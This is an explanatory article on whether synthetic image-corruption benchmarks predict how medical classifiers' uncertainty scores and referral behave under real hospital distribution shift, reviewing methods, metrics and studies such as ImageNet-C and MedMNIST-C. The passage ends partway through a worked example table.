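# Whether synthetic corruption benchmarks predict uncertainty quality under real clinical shift

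## Uncertainty scores, referral and distribution shift

An uncertainty score is a number that an image classifier attaches to a prediction, and it should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score should instead be lower. In medicine the main use of these scores is referral, in which the cases with the highest uncertainty scores go to a clinician and the model decides the rest, the retained cases, on its own. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute a score, and they usually compare them on existing test images that software has blurred, darkened or made noisy. Hospitals, however, use the scores on images from new scanners, new patient groups and later years. Studies disagree on whether good results on the altered images predict good results on the hospital images.

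Screening programmes photograph the retina to find diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. Experts grade each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form), and international guidelines send patients to an ophthalmologist from grade 2. Suppose a classifier returns a probability of 0.93 that a photograph shows grade 2 or worse, along with an uncertainty score. If the score is above a fixed value, the referral threshold, an expert looks at the photograph; otherwise the result goes out with no further review. This set-up comes from the RETINA benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022).

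A wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score is worse than a correct prediction with a high one, because the wrong prediction reaches the patient without expert review, while the correct one takes an expert a few minutes to check. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call the first kind of error a silent failure in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*.

A clinic can refer either a fixed share of photographs, such as the most uncertain 20 percent of each day's intake, or every photograph whose uncertainty score exceeds a fixed threshold. The two rules are equivalent on the source data, the data the developers used to train and tune the model, because the developers choose the threshold that refers 20 percent. At a new clinic, the fixed threshold may refer more or less than 20 percent if the scores shift, while the fixed share keeps the referral workload steady.

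### How a classifier arrives at a score

The last layer of a classification network outputs one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to 1. The largest is the softmax confidence, and one minus that value is the simplest uncertainty score. It needs no extra training or computation, but training on familiar images does not specifically train the network to give low confidence on unfamiliar ones. Another score is the entropy of the softmax values, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which takes all the classes into account and is largest when they are equally likely. With only two classes, both scores rank cases in the same order of uncertainty, which is why Bungert and colleagues report identical error-ranking results for the two on their skin-lesion and lung-nodule tasks and slightly different ones on chest X-rays.

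The other methods average several predictions instead of using one. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on, passes the same photograph through the network several times with different parts switched off, and averages the probabilities. Band and colleagues used five passes.

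A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several copies of a network, which differ because developers train them from different random starting points. Three to five copies are typical, and each one takes as much computation to train and run as a single network.

Variational inference starts from Bayesian statistics. An ordinary network has fixed weights, and a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights, so that the training data may leave some of them well pinned down and others loose. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, most often an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves during training. The training objective is

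$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q$ is the simple distribution over the weights $\theta$ and $p$ is the distribution assumed before training. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises $q$ for straying from $p$. For a new photograph, the software draws several sets of weights from $q$ and averages the resulting predictions. Monte Carlo dropout corresponds approximately to one special case of this procedure.

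The Laplace approximation estimates a distribution over the weights of an ordinary network that has already been trained. It measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The more steeply the loss rises, the more tightly the data constrain a weight, and the narrower the bell curve the method fits around its trained value. The method requires no retraining, and many users apply it only to the last layer to save computation.

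Temperature scaling can follow any of these methods. The developer divides the raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before applying the softmax function, and chooses it so that the stated probabilities match the observed rate of correct predictions on held-back source data. A temperature above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards the middle. For a single network with two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how photographs rank by uncertainty, so a clinic that refers a fixed share will refer the same ones. It does change the scores, so it can change which photographs a clinic refers if the clinic uses a fixed threshold.

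### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a photograph that is out of focus or a borderline case on which graders would disagree. More training photographs would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training, for example when a photograph was taken with a camera missing from the source data, and better training data would reduce it.

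Methods that average over several predictions allow an estimate of each part. Write $p$ for the prediction of one network, or of one pass through it, and use a bar for the average over all of them. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \overline{H(p)} + I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, is the epistemic part, and it measures how much the individual predictions differ. If two networks both give a probability of 0.5 for disease, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic. A single softmax network gives $I = 0$ for every photograph, even a very unusual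 one.

A referral system for new hospitals may miss errors if it uses only the epistemic part, because networks that learned from the same photographs can make the same mistake on a new one, which keeps $I$ small. Band and colleagues use the total because either part may lead to a wrong prediction. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) made mutual information their main referral score in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, but the variance of the ensemble's predictions and a score based on softmax confidence both ranked errors better on their internal data. This is one task on one data set, but it shows that a score designed to measure unfamiliarity may not find the most errors.

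### Four kinds of shift

The images a model is used on differ from its source data in several ways. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes these shifts using three variables: the patient's actual anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly; the diagnosis $Y$; and the image $X$, an imperfect measurement of the anatomy. Each kind of shift changes a different link between these variables.

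Corruption shift is a change that software makes to existing test images, with patients and labels unchanged. For example, a retinal photograph keeps its grade after software blurs it to imitate eye movement. Bungert and colleagues altered brightness and added motion blur, elastic distortion and random noise, each at several strengths.

Acquisition shift is a real change in how images are made, such as a different scanner, protocol, stain or clinic. It changes $P(X \mid Z)$, the distribution of images given the anatomy. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model that developers train on scans from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner and clinicians then use on ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

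Population shift is a real change in which patients are imaged or in how common the disease is. The research cohort in the same example consists mostly of older patients, whose brains differ in size and who get different tumours. Castro and colleagues separate the two kinds of change, defining population shift as a change in $P(Z)$ and prevalence shift as a change in $P(Y)$, but in practice they tend to occur together. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), for example, a skin-condition classifier moves from clinics in the United States to Australia and New Zealand, and the patients, the frequency of each condition and the season change.

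Manifestation shift is a real change in the forms the disease takes, $P(Z \mid Y)$. Bungert and colleagues produced one by training a skin-lesion classifier without any keratosis-like lesions (benign) or actinic keratoses (which they counted as malignant), then testing it on those lesions. Manifestation shift is easily confused with population shift. *RadEdit* (2023) distinguishes them by whether the disease itself looks different or the anatomy varies for reasons unrelated to the prediction target.

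Seen this way, a corruption is an artificial acquisition shift. It alters only $P(X \mid Z)$, so it may show how a change of scanner affects uncertainty scores, but not how a change of patients or disease forms does. It resembles a real change of scanner only to the extent that real scanners differ in the ways the software simulates.

Several things usually change at once when data come from a different hospital. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, which moved from one public ultrasound collection, TN5000, to another, TN3K, the share of malignant images fell from 71.5 to 38.4 percent. The two collections also marked nodule positions differently, so different procedures produced the crops fed to the model. A further change, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift, occurs when two centres apply different grading rules. This complicates any evaluation because a disagreement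 between graders then counts as a model error.

Separating the causes after the fact is also hard. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) observes that a change in image characteristics and a change in disease frequency can affect a model's outputs in much the same way. The remedies differ, however. Light recalibration of the outputs often corrects for a change in frequency, but only if nothing else has changed.

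### Measuring the quality of a score

An uncertainty score can be good because its values are accurate as probabilities or because it ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) recommends treating these as separate tasks, calibration and ranking. The usual measures each assess one or the other.

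Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Fifteen bins of equal width, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), are a common choice. Take 200 photographs. For 100 of them the confidence is 0.9 and 80 predictions are right; for the other 100 the confidence is 0.6 and 60 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

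The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and what turned out to be true. For two classes,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of disease and $y_i$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. The photograph with a probability of 0.93 contributes 0.005 if the patient has the disease and 0.865 if not. The version for many classes adds up the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the figure in a two-class task, so a reader comparing two papers should check which one they use. The Brier score responds to calibration and to ranking at once. That makes it a fair overall grade for the probabilities but a blunt instrument for judging referral.

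For referral the ranking matters most, and the standard measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the model retains, and risk is the error rate among them. Geifman and colleagues illustrate the curve with a network that sorts small everyday pictures into 100 classes. At full coverage it gets about 29 percent wrong. When it keeps only the more confident half, the error rate drops to about 6 percent. AURC averages such error rates over every possible coverage:

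$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k ,$$

where the cases stand in order from most to least confident and $e_{(i)}$ is 1 if the prediction in place $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower is better.

In an example with four cases, methods A and B use the same classifier, which gets one case wrong. Method A ranks that case second and method B ranks it last.

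| Cases retained | Error rate, method A | Error rate, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Mean (AURC) | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The accuracy is 75 percent in both columns, and only the order differs. Method B ranks the cases as well as any method can with this classifier, but its AURC is not zero because the one error still counts at full coverage. AURC therefore also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it rises at a new hospital, the classifier may be making more errors, the score may be separating errors from correct predictions less well, or both. Geifman and colleagues subtract the best attainable AURC to isolate the ranking, though later researchers found that the difference still varies with accuracy.

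Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise the more serious objection, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, that AURC penalizes errors near the top of the order far out of proportion. In the four-case example, moving the error from second place to first raises AURC from 0.27 to 0.52, a bigger jump than moving it from last place to second. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages a risk that divides the number of retained errors by all cases, including the referred ones. The two measures can favor different methods. Suppose that, among five cases with two errors, one method places the errors first and fifth and another places them second and third. AURC is 0.50 for the first method and 0.41 for the second, so the second wins. AUGRC is 0.24 and 0.28, so the first wins. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six real data sets and found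 that switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five. Most of the medical literature still reports AURC. When two tests rank methods differently, the reversal may therefore be partly due to where a few overconfident errors fall.

Versions of AURC also differ in small ways. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), on brain tumours, uses the plain mean over all numbers of retained cases, as above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the trapezoid rule to the curve and rescales the result. Some papers print the value as a percentage and others multiply it by 1,000. Absolute values are mostly unsafe to compare across papers, though comparisons within a paper are safe.

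The Pap smear study also shows how a score's scale can affect AURC. It trains and tests on five splits of the data, each with its own temperature, and the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate values. This is because a confidence of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in every split, even though temperature barely changes the order of predictions within each one.

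Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every photograph and is right nine times out of ten has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for referral because its scores don't separate errors from correct predictions. Halving every confidence value ruins the ECE but leaves AURC unchanged. Bungert and colleagues similarly note that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures.

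Comparing two tests of several methods calls for one more measure. Rank agreement is how similarly the tests order the same methods, and the usual figure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

for $n$ methods without ties, where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $j$. It runs from −1 (the order reverses) to 1 (the order is the same). If four methods finish A, B, C, D on corrupted images and B, A, C, D at a hospital, $\rho$ is 0.8, which looks high. Yet anyone who bought the winner of the corruption test bought the wrong method. The figure also ignores distances, so two methods that differ by a hair count as much as two that differ by a mile, and with only four or five methods a single swap moves it a great deal.

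### Three meanings of "predict"

Someone who claims that a corruption test predicts behaviour under real shift may mean any of three things, which need different evidence.

The claim may be that the quality of the scores falls as far at a new hospital as it did on the corrupted images. In the thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues developed their ensemble on TN5000, froze it and every setting, and ran it on TN3K. The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the AUC, the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher probability than a random benign one, fell from 0.94 to 0.79. A corruption test on the TN5000 images would have predicted the size of the loss if it had given an ECE near 0.190 and an AUC near 0.79. That standard is hard to meet because the test's designer also has to choose how strong the blur or noise should be.

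More often, the claim is that the methods keep their order, so that whichever score ranks errors best on corrupted images also does so at the hospital. Rank agreement measures this, and it can be high even when the first claim fails. If three methods have AURC values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 on corrupted images and 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 at the hospital, the order is preserved but the values on corrupted images are half those at the hospital. Conversely, if the values are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 on corrupted images and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 at the hospital, the mean AURC is the same but $\rho$ is −1. A researcher choosing a method for further work needs the order, and most benchmark tables serve that purpose.

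A hospital that installs the system has a third question, whether a referral threshold set beforehand still works. The threshold works if the error rate among retained cases stays under the hospital's accepted limit and the number of referrals stays within what its clinicians can read. AURC cannot answer this question, even when computed on the hospital's own images, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every uncertainty score were 0.1 higher at the new site, AURC would not change, but a fixed threshold would refer many more patients.

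Something close to this happened in the thyroid study. Its frozen rules sent an image to a radiologist if the ensemble's predictions differed too much or if the probability of malignancy fell in a middle range. They sent 31 percent of images for review on TN5000 and 84 percent on TN3K. TN3K contributed only 614 images, and the TN5000 files carry no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may have landed on both sides of a split and inflated the internal results. These problems with the data are unlikely to explain so large a gap, though. The rules erred on the side of caution, which left radiologists with most of the work they had before. If the scores at a new site are too low, the system refers too few patients, and clinicians see a lighter workload but no sign of the errors among the retained cases.

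## How corruption benchmarks are built and what they predict about accuracy

Labelled images from another hospital are expensive because they have to be obtained and then graded by experts. Software can blur or darken an existing test set at almost no cost, and every method under comparison is tested on the same altered images. Most medical corruption benchmarks follow a 2019 design developed outside medicine.

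### The ImageNet-C recipe

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 everyday classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of its validation images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

The method starts with labelled images that the tested networks have not trained on. Software applies 15 types of corruption to every image: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the set, all with the original labels. The mildest corruption is barely noticeable, and the most severe can make the object hard to recognise. Corruptions that vary in reality also vary between images,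 so each photograph gets its own fog pattern.

A network then classifies all 75 copies, and the researchers record its error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ for each corruption type $c$ and severity $s$. They add up the five error rates for a type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

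The error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others for any network. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 resulting values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

A relative version of the mCE measures how much a network's error rises when the images get worse, which the mCE itself does not show. It subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. In an invented example, AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of noisy images wrong at the five severities, and a newer network gets 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent wrong. The sums are 350 and 280, so the newer network has a corruption error of 80. On clean images, AlexNet gets 44 percent wrong and the newer network 24 percent. Subtracting these from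 the error at each severity leaves sums of 130 for AlexNet and 160 for the newer network, so the relative corruption error is 123. The newer network is more accurate at every severity, but its error rises more from its clean level.

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became a standard baseline, the clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness. DenseNet-121 was one exception. It makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6 percent) but has a better mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8).

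How a benchmark weights corruption types and sets severity levels affects how well it predicts performance in a real deployment. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The mCE instead weights all 15 types equally, though no clinic encounters noise, frost and JPEG damage equally often. It also averages over five severity levels, so the score depends on how severe the designer makes each one.

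### Uncertainty methods on corrupted images

ImageNet-C measures only accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used its corruptions to compare uncertainty methods, and was the standard reference for such comparisons for several years. Its results are now dated because the networks it tested, a 20-layer and a 50-layer ResNet, are old, but researchers still use its experimental design.

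The study applied 16 corruption types at five severities to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It compared seven methods: a single softmax network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and two versions that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The table gives the median over all corrupted copies, and lower is better in every column.

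| Method | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-10, Brier | ImageNet, ECE | ImageNet, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.723 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.363 | – | – |
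| Variational, last layer | 0.135 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.766 |

The deep ensemble came first in three of the four columns and was within 0.003 of the best score in the fourth. Variational inference on the last layer came last in three columns and next to last in the other. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. The wider networks did no better under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

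Temperature scaling did well on clean images and under mild corruption, but fell behind as corruption worsened. Its upper-quartile ECE across the corrupted CIFAR-10 copies (the value that a quarter of results exceed) was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. This makes sense because the developer chooses the temperature on clean images and doesn't adjust it afterwards.

The best method is the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the order of the rest is less consistent than Ovadia and colleagues describe. For the six methods run on both, the rank agreement calculated from the table is 0.6 by both ECE and Brier score. By Brier score, dropout ranks second on CIFAR-10 but fifth on ImageNet, behind the plain single network. Some of the gaps between methods are tiny (0.071 against 0.072), so part of the disagreement is probably chance. Even so, the corruptions were the same, and only the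 images and the network changed.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ranking of methods was different again. The shifted test images were digits that had been rotated or slid sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but the best Brier score, by a clear margin, under strong shift. The team could not get it to work on ImageNet, so the MNIST results alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for large photographs.

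Several of the study's tests used shifts other than software-generated corruption, including one on bacterial DNA sequences. The classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria and then tested on a mixture that included 60 classes they had never seen. The ensemble again ranked first, but fewer than 65 percent of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, so its confidence values were still not safe to act on.

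### Medical corruption benchmarks

Snow and frost are no use for testing a chest X-ray classifier, so for *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) kept the method but replaced the corruptions. They used 12 public datasets covering nine kinds of imaging, from breast ultrasound to abdominal CT, all at 224 by 224 pixels. For each kind, they searched the literature for the faults that occur in practice.

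Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. Tissue slides and blood smears also get stain deposits, air bubbles, blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. X-ray and CT images get four kinds of noise and gamma correction, a non-linear change of brightness that imaging software often applies. Photographs of skin lesions get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves and the characters that a camera prints over the picture. Retinal photographs get noise, defocus blur, motion blur, and reduced brightness and contrast.

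Di Salvo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, because some of the datasets have many more images of one class than another. They trained five networks on each dataset, starting from ImageNet weights, and averaged the results over all 12 datasets. ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4 percent on clean images to 56.2 on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121 fell from 79.8 to 59.4, VGG16 from 80.5 to 65.9 and AlexNet from 78.7 to 62.9. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other, lost about seven points, from 78.9 to 72.0.

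ResNet-50 comfortably beat AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but on MedMNIST-C it is worse than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the training sets, which range from 546 to more than 165,000 images and are mostly far smaller than ImageNet. The ranking of networks on one corruption benchmark did not carry over to another built the same way, which is a reason to doubt that it would carry over to hospitals, where more than the pixels changes. MedMNIST-C has no images from a second hospital for comparison, and its tests cover accuracy but not uncertainty scores.

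*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) does include uncertainty in its study of brain-tumour segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a scan belong to the tumour. The study applied eight corruptions to MRI scans at five severities, including noise, motion blur, defocus, low resolution and changes of contrast. It measured quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. It compared U-Net, the standard network for this task, with Attention U-Net, a variant that learns to suppress irrelevant background. Both used Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes per image.

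Attention U-Net's Dice score for the whole tumour fell from 0.990 on clean scans to 0.089 under severe Gaussian noise. At severity 3, a change of contrast did the most damage, reducing Attention U-Net's score by 75.6 percent and the plain U-Net's by 60.2 percent. Attention U-Net still scored higher than the plain U-Net on seven of the eight corruptions.

The uncertainty score, the average entropy over an image slice, rose as the scans got worse. At noise severity 3, its correlation with segmentation error was 0.53. The score also separated failed slices, those with a Dice score below 0.65, from the others with an AUC of 0.843, so a randomly chosen failed slice would have a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one about one time in six.

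The study is weak evidence about hospitals, however, because none of the 60 scans came from a patient. A simulator produced the heads, the tumours and the scanner noise, and the researchers call the simulated data easier and more controlled than real data. The results also depend heavily on severity. Under Gaussian noise, Attention U-Net still scored 0.986 at severity 2, so the collapse happens at a higher severity. At level 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, on scans rescaled so that the head has a standard deviation of 1. If the software adds the noise after the rescaling, the noise is stronger than the anatomy. The researchers say that level 5 is rare in clinics, which seems right, so an average over all five levels gives a lot of weight to scans a radiographer would repeat.

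### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

Most developers randomly flip, crop, recolour and sometimes blur their training images, a practice called augmentation, so that the network does not learn accidental details. If these alterations are close to the corruptions in the test, the network does well because it has already seen those kinds of damage, and its score is a poor guide to how it will handle damage it has not seen.

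Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since doing so would lead them to overestimate a network's robustness. They supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for use during development. They allow other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, and ask anyone who does train on the 15 corruptions to say so clearly. The boundary is a bit arbitrary, because uniform noise is not very different from Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15.

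In MedMNIST-C, Di Salvo and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with the benchmark's own corruptions as augmentation, drawing a random type and strength for each image, and tested it on the corrupted test sets. This raised the average AUC by 9.2 points from a baseline of 84.1. When they held out whole families of corruption from training, for example by training on noise, colour and digital corruptions and testing on blur, the gain fell to 4.0 points. More than half of the original gain therefore came from training on the same kinds of corruption that appeared in the test.

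The gain varied widely between datasets. On the kidney-tissue images, the largest dataset, it fell from 9.3 points to 0.9, while on skin lesions it fell from 16.3 to 6.8. RandAugment, a general-purpose recipe with no medical content, gained 3.9 points on average. The medically designed corruptions therefore did about as well as a generic method when tested on held-out families. Even their 4.0-point average may overstate the benefit in hospitals, because the held-out corruptions are also software effects and the test includes no real hospital changes. RandAugment includes brightness and contrast changes, so part of its gain also comes from overlap with the test.

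Differences in training recipes can confound a comparison of uncertainty methods. Suppose one group trains an ensemble with heavy blur and noise augmentation, another trains a dropout network with only flips and crops, and the ensemble ranks first on blurred and noisy images. Nobody can tell whether averaging several networks or the augmentation helped. A fair comparison requires all methods to share one training recipe, and that recipe must leave out the test corruptions for the result to be informative.

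### Do robust networks stay robust on natural images?

Everyday photographs are a good place to test whether corruption benchmarks predict accuracy under real changes, since there are hundreds of trained networks to compare and several test sets with such changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They call a shift natural if it uses unmodified images and synthetic if it alters existing ones. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure; ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes; and still frames from two video collections.

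They first needed a way to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one network's accuracy falls from 80 percent on the standard test to 75 percent under shift, and another's falls from 90 to 76. The second network is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Ranking the two by accuracy under shift would favor the second because it was more accurate on the standard test.

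Their solution relies on a regularity. When they plotted accuracy under natural shift against standard accuracy for the 78 networks that had ordinary training, the points fell close to a line. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, with an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, and on ObjectNet it was 0.95. So standard accuracy alone tells a researcher roughly what accuracy to expect under shift. Effective robustness is the part above that expectation:

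$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy under shift, and $\beta$ the value on the line. If the line gives 63 percent for a network with 75 percent standard accuracy, and the network gets 65, its effective robustness is 2 points. A network with no special robustness scores zero, however accurate it is.

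Taori and colleagues then checked whether networks with high robustness to corruptions also had high effective robustness on natural images. The correlation was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet, but higher on the two collections of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. They call the relation weak at most, which is fair for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The video correlations are not negligible, though, and Taori and colleagues say they cannot yet explain them.

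Averaging many corruptions might hide a few useful ones. When the team looked at corruptions individually, brightness and Gaussian blur correlated better with the natural shifts than most others did. But networks trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur gained no substantial effective robustness on the new test sets. A corruption can therefore be a fair indicator of which existing networks will cope with natural shifts even if training on it doesn't help them do so. Training on corruptions mostly made networks robust to those same corruptions, in line with the MedMNIST-C result. One of the video collections was again an exception. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate there than the same network trained without them.

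Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only change that helped on several natural shifts. The benefit was small, and the best case on ImageNetV2 reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, were more hopeful. They suspected that the problem was the choice of corruptions, with existing benchmarks containing too many of some kinds and too few of others. They measured how much each pair of 40 candidate corruptions overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on each one makes a network more robust to the other. A clustering algorithm then divided the 40 into six categories. Five have an obvious meaning (spatial changes, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

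A separate check with 21 networks supported the categories. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. Laugros and colleagues then drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each design and correlated the 21 networks' loss of accuracy on each benchmark with their loss on five natural test sets. With six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Larger benchmarks had higher correlations, up to 0.748 with three corruptions from every category. With 12 corruptions, the correlation was 0.740 when they were spread evenly over the categories and 0.680 in the most lopsided designs.

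These gains are small and don't hold everywhere. On average, the new designs had higher correlations than ImageNet-C and the related ImageNet-P, neither of which exceeded 0.702. On ImageNetV2, however, both older benchmarks did better, with correlations of at least 0.857 against 0.785 for the best random design. Laugros and colleagues don't know why the older benchmarks did better there.

The strongest claim for corruption tests comes from a study of street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, which contains photographs of cities in Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They tested the networks on corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, which contains similar scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They used only corruption severity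 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes.

The average score on the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. The researchers concluded that robustness can be tested without photographing bad weather, but their own results for single conditions give reason to doubt this.

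| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow was a good guide to real snow, even though the two don't look much alike. Synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog, and synthetic frost was a better one. Apparently a corruption can share a name with a real condition and still affect the network differently. This is discouraging for medical benchmarks, because their designers choose corruptions by what they are meant to imitate. The brightness result is easier to explain, because the ImageNet-C brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker.

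### Raw performance and the loss beyond clean accuracy

The three studies report very different correlations, with 0.24 in one and 0.759 in another. Much of the difference comes from what they correlate. Agnihotri and colleagues use raw scores from networks ranging from the 2015 U-Net to models from 2023. The later networks are generally better on any kind of image, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate highly, whether or not the corruptions resemble the weather.

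Suppose three networks classify 60, 80 and 90 percent of clean images correctly. A corruption cuts each network's odds of a correct answer to a quarter of their value on clean images, and a natural shift cuts them to half, so no network is more robust than another.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Natural-shift accuracy | Loss, corrupted | Loss, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
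| A | 60 | 27 | 43 | 33 | 17 |
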